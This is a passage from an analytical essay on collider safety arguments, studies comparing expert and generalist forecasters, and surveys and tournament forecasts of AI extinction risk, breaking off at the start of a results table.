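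Jaffe and colleagues disliked this approach. Dar and colleagues had assumed that strangelets could form only from the heaviest nuclei, only at RHIC's energy or above, and only at rest in the middle of the collision. Jaffe and colleagues saw no physical reason for these assumptions and thought lower energies were, if anything, more dangerous. They warned that no one can set a limit on the risk if people may assume whatever physics they like.

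Even Dar and colleagues' worst case left a gap in the astronomical argument. A strangelet that lived for more than a ten-millionth of a second could stop in the material around RHIC and begin to grow, but an equally short-lived one made in space would decay long before a star formed. Wagner was right about this gap, and Jaffe and colleagues thanked him and the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent for correspondence on it. They also credited Wagner with suggesting a new danger, that positive strangelets might grow by fusing with light nuclei. He was wrong about this, as they calculated that such fusion would practically never happen at room temperature.

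### Kent and the 120 expected deaths

Kent accepted that the theoretical arguments were generally regarded as convincing. He asked instead whether the limits from astronomy were reassuring by themselves, as both groups had first suggested. A risk of 2 in 100 million sounds negligible, but an accident would kill all six billion people then alive:

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120 expected deaths.

Kent argued that no government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, and that a gamble with the same expected number of deaths is at least as bad. The table shows the expected deaths implied by each of the main limits on the risk. The first three limits are based on the Moon, whose surface contains iron and has no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays.

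| Evidence | Assumption about what makes dangerous strangelets | Upper limit on the risk over ten years | Expected deaths at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Moon's survival (Jaffe and colleagues) | Iron striking iron, even below RHIC's energy | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| The Moon's survival | Iron striking iron, only at RHIC's energy or above | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| The Moon's survival | Nuclei as heavy as gold striking iron, even below RHIC's energy | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
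| The supernova rate (Dar and colleagues) | Only the heaviest nuclei, only at RHIC's energy or above | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |

As Kent stressed, these figures are upper limits on the risk, not estimates of it. The true risk could be zero in every row, and it is zero if current theory is right. But anyone who relies only on a limit has to be willing to accept a risk that large.

By that standard, both groups had misdescribed their results. Dar and colleagues wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, but their limit allows a high probability of disaster at some point in that time. The first version of the Brookhaven review described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised such remarks, the reviewers withdrew them and said in the revised version that they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent understood that the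 US government had relied partly on the first version when it authorised RHIC, and Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version in April 2003.

Risk analysts routinely multiply probabilities by losses, but Alvaro De Rújula, who led the CERN group, called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. Anyone who rejects the method for extinction needs to say what should replace it.

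Kent's own standard was much stricter than avoiding 120 expected deaths. Under British policy on nuclear waste, the risk of killing about five people could not exceed one in a million per year. Scaling this to the world's population gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, and counting future generations would lower it to about 10⁻²². Only one of the astronomical limits on strangelets was well below 10⁻¹⁵ per year. Jaffe and colleagues obtained it, about 10⁻²¹ over ten years, by recalculating the supernova limit on the assumption that iron nuclei could also make strangelets, even at energies lower than RHIC's. That assumption came from theory, so meeting Kent's standard still meant trusting the theory. Kent partly accepted the objection that the standard leaves out the benefits of the research, but replied that benefits might justify a risk without making it negligible.

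### A limit from the age of the Earth

Tegmark and Bostrom tried to correct for a different weakness, which is that observers can only find themselves in places that have not been destroyed. This matters most for vacuum decay, because nobody could see the bubble destroying another region before it reached them.

Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, to estimate how often disasters could sterilise regions of space. If this happened often, few late-forming planets would survive long enough to have observers, and most observers would live on planets that formed early. An observer on a planet as young as ours would then be unusual. Using a model of when habitable planets formed, they concluded with 99.9% confidence that such disasters strike a given place less than about once in a billion years.

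The Brookhaven review implied that nature produces the relevant collisions at least a thousand times as often as colliders do. Dividing by a thousand gives an annual accelerator risk below 10⁻¹², or 0.006 expected deaths a year. This limit is only half the strictest one in the table, which works out at 2 × 10⁻¹² per year, and is still a thousand times Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵. It also assumes that natural collisions are equivalent to a collider's, so it does not cover slow strangelets. If Thomas is right that survival counts as ordinary evidence, the correction for lucky observers was unnecessary.

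### White dwarfs and the LHC

For the LHC, the main worry shifted to black holes. Critics asked why anyone should risk the planet on the assumption that black holes would evaporate through Hawking radiation, which nobody had observed. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) thought the case for Hawking radiation very strong, but they assumed for the sake of argument that black holes would not evaporate and asked what stable ones would do.

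Most microscopic black holes produced in particle collisions would start with an electric charge, because they would form from charged quarks. Charged objects lose energy in matter at a well-known rate, and Giddings and Mangano found that the Earth or the Sun would stop any charged black hole that cosmic rays could make at the LHC's energies. Both bodies have survived for billions of years, so charged black holes must be harmless.

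Neutral black holes are harder to rule out. They would interact only through gravity, and one made by a cosmic ray would hit about one particle as it passed through the Earth and back into space. The LHC might make one slow enough to stay in the Earth, so the Earth's survival is almost no evidence that neutral black holes made there would be harmless.

Giddings and Mangano turned to white dwarfs, dead stars that pack roughly the mass of the Sun into the volume of the Earth. A white dwarf is dense enough to stop even a fast black hole, which would then grow about 19,000 times as fast as inside the Earth. The outcome depends on the distance over which the extra dimensions strengthen gravity. If it is less than about 20 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), a black hole would take longer than the Sun's remaining life to damage the Earth. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes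 would have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can still see. The two ranges overlap, so no distance leaves the Earth in danger.

In one version, with seven dimensions of space and time, a black hole would consume a white dwarf within 80 million years. Astronomers know of suitable white dwarfs more than a billion years old. Giddings and Mangano used only stars with weak magnetic fields, because cosmic rays would lose energy in a strong field before reaching the surface. They also assumed that a black hole would grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in the star. Neutron stars, which are denser still, provided a second check, although their strong magnetic fields made the calculation less certain.

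After this work, the case for the LHC's safety no longer depended on Hawking radiation. A disaster would require extra dimensions of the right kind, black holes that do not evaporate but still lose their charge, and a serious mistake in physicists' understanding of white dwarfs.

CERN published its official safety review, by Ellis and colleagues, at the same time. The review adopted these results for black holes. For strangelets, it could draw on eight years of RHIC data, which matched a simple model based on temperature and density. The model implied that the LHC would be even less likely than RHIC to make strangelets. The review found no basis for "any conceivable threat".

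### Plaga's objection

The physicist Rainer Plaga replied in *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (2008) that Giddings and Mangano had considered only black holes that evaporate at once and black holes that never radiate. He described a third kind, based on a published theory, which radiates weakly when small and more strongly as it grows. In his example, a black hole would grow to about one kilogram within milliseconds. Its radiation would then push matter away so strongly that the black hole could absorb only as much as it gave off. It would stay at that size, releasing as much energy every second as a 12-megaton bomb.

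Such a black hole could ruin the Earth without noticeably affecting a white dwarf. In Plaga's example, it would produce about one ten-thousandth of the heat the star already loses as it cools, so the survival of white dwarfs would not rule it out. Plaga also questioned whether white dwarfs would stop the lightest black holes, for which no reliable theory exists. He accepted Giddings and Mangano's calculations and disputed only their starting assumptions.

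Giddings and Mangano answered in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008) that the scenario was inconsistent. A rough check suggests why physicists found it hard to believe. Plaga's one-kilogram black hole has a radius of a ten-thousandth of a millimetre, and by the standard theory a black hole that size gives off about a millionth of a watt. Plaga's formula gives 5 × 10¹⁶ watts. For Plaga's scenario to work, a black hole would have to radiate far less than the standard theory predicts when newly formed, because otherwise it would vanish, and far more than predicted once it had grown. Plaga replied in an added appendix and did not withdraw his conclusion.

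His scenario is very probably wrong, but it shows that Giddings and Mangano had not covered every kind of black hole a physicist might propose, just as the Castle Bravo designers had not covered every reaction.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this problem into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. A catastrophe can happen either when the argument is sound or when it is flawed, and these cases cannot overlap, so their probabilities add up:

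P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true. A safety report gives only this number, because it cannot include the chance that its whole argument is mistaken.

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, and that such reports contain a serious flaw 1 time in 1,000. Suppose also that, if the argument is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. Then

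P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The risk is about a thousand times what the report said, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. They also count about 30 steps in Dar and colleagues' argument. Even if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one.

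The result depends just as much on the danger if the argument is flawed, and nobody has data on that danger. The next table keeps the report's figure at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at 1 in 1,000.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | About 1 in a billion |

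If the last row is right, the possibility of error hardly matters. Jaffe and colleagues said that a loophole in the astronomical limits does not make strangelets any more likely. All four conditions for a strangelet disaster would still have to hold. If each had a 1 in 10 chance and they were independent, the chance of disaster would be 1 in 10,000 even without the astronomical limits, and most specialists would put the chances much lower.

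Ord and colleagues agreed that this number was the hardest to estimate, but thought the burden of proof lay with those who wanted to run the machine. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without an argument.

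The physics in the safety reviews provides part of that argument, because a catastrophe needs several unlikely things to be true together. But it can't support extremely small figures. Johnson reports in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) that Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. If Mangano's argument had even a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 10⁻³⁷ to keep the overall risk below 10⁻⁴⁰, and nobody knows enough about undiscovered physics to claim that.

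Independent arguments can reduce the chance of error, just as independent backup systems reduce the chance of a reactor accident. Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano for building their case in layers, with the evidence from white dwarfs needed only if the theory of black hole evaporation is wrong. However, a deep enough mistake about gravity could undermine more than one layer.

### What years of safe running show

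RHIC began colliding nuclei in 2000 and ran for about 25 years. The LHC has operated, with long breaks, since 2009. Neither has harmed the planet, but that is almost no evidence about the risks in dispute. If each year counts as one trial, 25 safe years rule out only annual risks above about 11%.

In some scenarios, the damage would not yet be visible after 25 years. Giddings and Mangano calculated that, with six dimensions of space and time, a stable black hole might take tens of thousands of years to consume the Earth.

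The measurements made during those years support the insiders more than the absence of a disaster does. Ellis and colleagues explained that RHIC's data tested the model of particle production behind the later strangelet estimates. Experimenters at the LHC have also looked for microscopic black holes without finding any.

### Can physicists review their own experiments?

The people best able to follow the calculations had careers that depended on particle physics. Wilczek sat on the panel that judged the danger he had publicised. Four of the five people who wrote CERN's review worked in the lab's theory division, and one of them, Mangano, had co-written the study that the review relied on for its conclusions about black holes.

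Johnson points out that the grounds for calling colliders safe from black holes also changed over time. In 1999 the Brookhaven reviewers said that gravity was far too weak to make one. When theorists proposed that the LHC might make them, physicists relied on Hawking radiation, and by 2008 they had added an argument based on white dwarfs. The 1999 argument concerned a less powerful machine, and Giddings and Mangano added the white dwarf argument because they took the critics' doubt seriously. The changes therefore don't show that physicists were looking for reasons to support a fixed conclusion, though a suspicious reader might think so.

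Both insiders and outsiders found mistakes. Dar and colleagues, writing from inside CERN, showed that slow strangelets were a problem for the usual cosmic-ray argument. Wagner and Kent drew attention to strangelets that would decay in space, and Kent corrected the reviewers' account of what their own limits meant. Kent was not wholly an outsider, since CERN supported his work financially. His paper mistakenly doubled one of the Brookhaven limits, and he corrected it in 2015 after Johnson, a lawyer, questioned the figure.

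The insiders were almost certainly right that the colliders were safe. They were weaker at interpreting small probabilities and at deciding how much risk the public should bear, in which particle physicists have no special training. Because they routinely published their full calculations, other people could find these faults.

Lawyers have suggested ways to make review less dependent on the colliders' builders. Johnson argues that a judge who cannot follow the physics can still examine how the reviewers worked, what they stood to lose, and how well the underlying theories have held up. Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, proposed in *Catastrophe* (2004) that a government board should have the power to stop exceptionally dangerous research. The nuclear physicist Joseph Kapusta discussed Posner's proposals in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008)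 and put more faith in better communication between scientists and the public. Better communication would calm unreasonable fears, but it would not have corrected the Brookhaven review's claim of a "comfortable margin", which was already clear.

Ord and colleagues recommend that one team assess the risk as objectively as it can, that another make the strongest case for danger, and that the two take turns criticising each other's work. Kent wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to take part, and society to agree on an acceptable risk well before a machine was finished. Physicists have at least started early on assessing the next generation of colliders. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, examined a proposed machine about seven times as powerful as the LHC and ruled out stable charged black holes there too.

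## Studies that compare experts with generalists across many forecasts

Six famous cases are too few to establish how often insiders or outsiders are right. If insiders had come closer to the truth in three of them, the 95% confidence interval for their success rate would run from about 12% to 88%. Some researchers have collected hundreds or thousands of judgements and checked them against what happened. Most of those judgements concerned ordinary questions, such as election results or the amount of fish caught in a lake, so they are better evidence of forecasters' general habits than of their skill at predicting catastrophes.

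### Experts' error margins

WASH-1400 and the National Academy's 1979 ozone report both gave error ranges that looked too narrow, and researchers have found the same fault in many other fields.

Psychologists test for it by asking people for a range that they are 98% sure contains the true value of some quantity. The true value should fall outside only 2% of such ranges. In experiments described by CCSP (2008), a draft US government report on scientific uncertainty, the true value fell outside 5% to 50% of them.

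Physicists are trained to estimate errors, but they too have published margins that were too narrow. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) compared published error margins with later, better measurements. For 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% of the true values fell outside the range meant to contain 98% of them. In seven smaller sets of measurements, the share ran from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%. In 1941, for example, the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a figure for the speed of light of 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The true figure is about 16 kilometres per second higher, four times the stated margin.

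Hynes and Vanmarcke (1976), in *Reliability of Embankment Performance Predictions*, asked seven prominent soil engineers how much more earth a test embankment on clay could carry before it failed. Each engineer also gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer. The answer lay outside all seven ranges. If the ranges had been sound and the engineers' errors independent, the chance of this would have been 1 in 128 (0.5⁷). The errors were probably not independent, since the engineers were judging the same clay with similar theories, so the result is weaker evidence of overconfidence than seven independent misses would be. For the same reason, if a regulator consults seven experts and they agree, they may all be making the same mistake.

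Shlyakhter (1994) measured experts' overconfidence in physical measurements, population projections and US energy projections, and proposed using past errors to widen new risk estimates. Shlyakhter described large errors with an exponential curve, which falls much more slowly than the usual bell curve. An error of more than five standard deviations has a chance of about 1 in 1.7 million on a bell curve, but about 1 in 150 if the chance of an error beyond x standard deviations falls as e⁻ˣ. The choice of curve therefore matters most for rare accidents, which often happen because some quantity, such as the height of a tsunami, is far from what the designers expected.

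### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Overconfidence would be less of a problem if regulators could tell which experts to trust. In the late 1980s the mathematician Roger Cooke developed a test for this, and analysts have since used it in fields including nuclear safety and volcanology.

The analyst asks each expert about quantities in their field whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, the expert gives a middle estimate and a range with a 90% chance of containing the true value. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke 2018) explains the scoring with an example of ten questions, where about one true value should fall outside the expert's ranges. A well-calibrated expert would have three or more outside about 7% of the time, four or more about 1% of the time, and five or more about 0.2% of the time. The full accuracy score is a probability of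 this kind, so a very low score means that bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The analyst multiplies it by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, and uses the result to weight each expert's answers to the questions that nobody can answer yet.

In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) gathered 49 of these studies, with 530 experts and 580 questions. About three-quarters of the experts failed the accuracy test at the 5% level, which only about one in twenty accurate experts would fail.

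Reputation is little help in identifying accurate experts. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts rated one another. The ratings matched years of experience and publication records, but not accuracy.

The differences between experts were also too large to be luck. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, so that each imaginary expert had a random mix of the real experts' answers. In 20 of the 49 panels, the real experts' average accuracy was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. If the experts had differed only by chance, this would have happened in about two or three panels.

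A study of invasive species in the Great Lakes shows how the weighting works. Nine experts answered 13 test questions on subjects such as commercial fishing and the cost of using lake water. Their accuracy scores ranged from 0.45 to about one in a billion. Giving all nine equal weight produced a combined score of 0.044, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Weighting them by performance raised the score to 0.928, and only two of the nine received any weight. The comparison favors performance weighting, because the study used the same 13 questions to set the weights and to test the result.

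For a fairer test, Cooke and colleagues set the weights using about 80% of each study's questions and checked them on the rest. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies, mainly because it gave narrower ranges, but its average accuracy score was slightly lower (0.43 compared with 0.54). That tradeoff is good for someone who wants a precise forecast of fish catches, but less clearly good for a regulator who mainly wants to avoid understating a disaster.

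Much of the improvement came from asking experts how uncertain they were. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their middle estimates was 533, but the true number was 200. When analysts combined the experts' full ranges, even with equal weights, the middle of the combined forecast was close to 200. Across all the studies, averaging the middle estimates gave typical errors 1.46 times as large as combining the ranges with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with weights based on performance.

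Cooke has an interest in his method's success, but he has published the data for others to check. The studies compared specialists only with one another, so they can't show whether specialists beat generalists. Testing that requires asking both groups the same questions.

### Tetlock's 284 experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock made the best-known comparison of this kind in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the project ran for almost 20 years. Experts rated the chances of three possible outcomes on each question, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. Tetlock scored their calibration and how well they told likely events from unlikely ones.

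*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports a total of about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. The experts were overconfident and struggled to beat even simple statistical models. Specialists making predictions in their own fields also struggled to beat experts from other fields.

Tetlock has since rejected the claim, often repeated by journalists, that the experts did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. The experts also had little reason to try hard, because the study had no public winners or losers and Tetlock had promised them anonymity to get them to take part. The generalists were professionals forecasting outside their own specialities, not ordinary members of the public. The study therefore suggests that special knowledge of a region adds little to good general knowledge of politics, at least for forecasts of up to five years.

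According to CXO Advisory's summary of the book, specialists also overestimated the chance of rare events more than generalists did. NASA's managers and the makers of CFCs underestimated the risks, but they had a product to defend, whereas a specialist in political crises has no stake in the world appearing calm. Knowing a subject well does not by itself push people towards either alarm or complacency.

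### Superforecasters and the 30% claim

From 2011 a US intelligence research agency, IARPA, ran a tournament in which five research teams forecast the answers to more than 200 questions. The subjects included oil prices, clashes in the East China Sea and changes of leader in Russia and Zimbabwe. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped lead, won with a large group of volunteers. In 86.2% of its daily forecasts, its best method gave the actual outcome a probability above 50%.

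Each year the project put its top 2% of forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. Their scores did not slip back towards the average the next year, as would be expected if they had merely been lucky. However, Tetlock and colleagues attribute much of the project's success to the way it combined forecasts. Recruiting better forecasters, training them and letting them work together each improved accuracy by about 10%, while the statistical method of combining their answers improved it by 35% over a plain average.

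The tournament became famous for another result, leaked to the *Washington Post*, which suggested that the best amateurs had beaten intelligence analysts with access to classified information by 30%. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of the research consultancy Arb traced this claim to an unpublished study that had compared the Good Judgment Project with a prediction market in which the analysts bet on outcomes.

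The project gave more weight to people with good track records and then pushed the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%, while the analysts' market did neither. When the project's volunteers also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. The researchers also picked the project's best method after seeing the results, although they replied that several other methods came within 2% of it.

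The study also did not test superforecasters separately. Leech and Yagudin first wrote that it had, then corrected this after readers objected. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, says it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. One reader pointed out that the analysts may not have been specialists on the questions they answered, since an expert on the Horn of Africa could bet on the price of the rouble.

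In *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), written for the think tank IFP, Leech and Yagudin reported that in a fair comparison the amateurs had an advantage of about 10%, too small to be statistically significant. Yagudin helps run a group of professional forecasters, so this conclusion went against his interest.

There is little evidence from other subjects. Leech and Yagudin found only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, using 217 questions on infectious diseases. The experienced forecasters were about 3% more accurate than the experts, but people who were both did best. The experts had volunteered to make forecasts, so they may have been better at it than most of their colleagues.

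Generalists have done better than experts on some events and worse on others. Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, beat a panel of experts at predicting American COVID-19 cases and deaths. But US intelligence was warning of a Russian invasion of Ukraine from early December 2021, while Metaculus users did not put the chance above 50% until mid-February. On 18 February, days before the battle for Kyiv, forecasters gave only a 15% chance that Russian troops would enter the city.

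Leech and Yagudin remain 99% confident that skilled forecasters beat the general public, and 95% confident that they beat simple statistical models. They doubt only that forecasters have a large advantage over specialists. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment objected that most of the studies in the review did not include superforecasters. That is a fair criticism of any claim that superforecasters have no advantage, but it also means that few studies support such an advantage.

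### Forecasts over 25 years

Many dangers of a new technology take decades to appear, but tournament questions usually close much sooner. Tetlock asked a few longer-range questions in 1988 and 1997, and by 2022 he could score the answers. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) found that specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

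*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports how often forecasters gave a higher probability to a country that got the weapons than to one that did not. On the 25-year questions, specialists did this 97% of the time and generalists 89%. The specialists' lead was larger on longer-range forecasts.

This is the best evidence here in favour of specialists, and it concerns a serious danger. But Tetlock and colleagues point out that it was easy to see that Pakistan was more likely than Ireland to build a nuclear bomb. The score also doesn't measure calibration, because a specialist who doubled every probability would rank the countries in the same order and get the same score. The researchers list other weaknesses, including small samples, a crude definition of an expert and too little time for the forecasters to think.

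Tetlock and colleagues also tested how far the result depended on luck by rescoring the forecasts as if history had gone differently. The specialists' lead grew in a scenario where Iran had acquired a nuclear bomb before 2022, but disappeared in one where a nuclear war had broken out. Even the result of a 25-year comparison can depend on a single event that nearly happened, or that one group took more seriously than the other.

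### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Outsiders often warn of dangers without giving a probability. Researchers cannot score such warnings in a tournament, but they can check how often the warnings were wrong. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, found 88 cases in which critics said governments had regulated a danger that did not exist, and agreed with the critics in only four.

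They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted on the suspected risk and scientists later had "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the risk did not exist. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a later chapter by two of them, Hansen and Tickner, lists all the cases and gives the following totals.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
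| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would raise another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms were a warning that the sweetener saccharin caused cancer, resistance to treating food with radiation, and a prediction that a maize disease would return. The swine flu alarm did the most harm. After a new strain infected twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey and one died, President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people received the vaccine, some of whom died from its side effects, and the epidemic never came. Specialists in infectious disease had raised the alarm. They reasoned that every earlier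 new strain had led to a major epidemic, but they had only a few cases to go on. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer.

In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected that the authors had labelled risks "real" when nobody had shown any harm. For example, they had treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and uncertain statistical links as proven causes. Cox argued that such criteria could make even a non-existent risk count as real, which might explain why the authors found so few false alarms.

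The list partly supports this criticism. It counts the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although food regulators generally consider it safe in normal amounts. Hansen and Tickner also applied uneven standards, since they needed high confidence that no harm existed to call something a false alarm, but only a hazard and some exposure to it to call something a real risk. They accept that their sorting was partly subjective and other researchers might reach different totals. With 88 subjects to cover, they also made at least one factual mistake, writing that WASH-1400 had ignored human error, which it had examined at length.

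The definition matters even more for judging forecasters. It suits a study of overregulation but leaves out many mistaken warnings. For example, the claim that the vaccine causes autism was wrong and persuaded some parents to refuse the vaccine, but it does not count as a false alarm because no government restricted the vaccine.

The share of false alarms also depends heavily on the unsettled cases. Hansen and Tickner classed 32 cases as either real risks or false alarms, and four of these, or one in eight, were false alarms. If all 32 unsettled cases also proved false, the share would be 36 out of 64, or 56%. Neither figure applies to warnings in general, because the list contains only cases that critics had already attacked. The study shows that the critics chose their examples carelessly. One book included ozone loss in 1994, six years after NASA's panel had confirmed it. But the study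 does not support Hansen and Tickner's broader claim that false alarms are rare compared with missed dangers.

### Rare disasters and forgotten cases

Few of these studies provide much evidence about disasters as rare as those feared from reactors or colliders. Tournament organisers prefer questions that will have a clear answer within months, and Cooke's test needs questions with known answers. Forecasts for ten years or more are harder to check, partly because many are too vague to score, according to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did ask specialists and superforecasters about human extinction, but its main questions run to 2100.

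Even a clear question about a rare disaster usually reveals little about who forecasts better. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a survey from October 2005 that asked experts how likely H5N1 bird flu was to begin spreading efficiently between people within three years. The virus did not do so. Someone who had put the chance at 1% had given that outcome a 99% chance, and someone who had said 20% had given it 80%, so the result favors the first forecast by a factor of only about 1.2.

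Historians could supply more cases, but they mostly study the striking ones. People remember Challenger because it exploded in front of television cameras, and Asilomar because scientists had publicly stopped their own experiments. If an engineer gave an accurate estimate of a small risk and nothing went wrong, hardly anyone would write about it. Collections of cases can be selective too. The European Environment Agency's 2001 volume on early warnings included only cases in which people had ignored the warning. Its editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received none they thought suitable.

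A complete list of warnings would still be hard to score, because people act on some of them. Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and programmers warned in the 1990s that these programs would mistake 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs to prevent this "Y2K" failure, and only minor problems followed. Sceptics pointed out that countries such as Italy had done much less and also had few problems, but those countries generally relied less on computers and could use software that suppliers elsewhere had already fixed. The faults programmers found in testing show that the danger was real, but it is hard to know how much damage they would have done, because hardly anyone left an important system unrepaired.

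## How far the earlier cases apply to AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, asked superforecasters and specialists the same questions about human extinction. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October with 169 participants, who made forecasts, debated them in teams and revised them. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert gave it 3%, about eight times as much.

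Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, also reports the answers to a broader question and to two questions the institute asked after the tournament. Those two concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labour or that change the world just as profoundly.

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
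| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Human extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

Only some participants answered the last two questions, and their original forecasts of extinction were a little lower, at 0.225% for superforecasters and 2% for experts. When told to assume AGI by 2070, the superforecasters more than quadrupled their forecast and the experts tripled theirs, but the experts' forecast was still six times as high. Doubt about whether AGI will arrive therefore explains only a small part of the disagreement.

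Neither group thought the danger negligible. If we multiply the risk by the population, as Kent did for RHIC, a 0.38% risk to eight billion people comes to about 30 million expected deaths. When the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the threats to humanity, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### Surveys of AI researchers and expert panels

Researchers who build AI give similar or higher figures. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its 2023 survey of thousands of them reports a median of 5% for extinction or something like it, or 10% under one of the question's four wordings. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task.

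Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* links concern about extinction to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. It reports critics' complaint that speculative dangers distract society from harms AI already does, such as discrimination. That complaint is about priorities and doesn't bear on whether 5% is too high. Worried researchers may also be more likely to reply to the surveys, and wording can greatly change the answers. When the tournament's organisers surveyed the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% with one phrasing of the question and 1 in 15 million with another.

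The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly polls experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, its survey from May and June 2026, the experts estimated the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Their median was 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if by 2030 it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

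Superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts about smaller AI disasters. They gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Experts gave 62% and the public 35%. So someone can expect serious AI accidents and still think extinction very unlikely.

The two groups also now agree about the pace of progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

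Experts and superforecasters may both still be underestimating the speed of AI progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts of the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, but an Anthropic model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

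### How accurate the tournament's forecasters have been

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups' clearest error was underestimating AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
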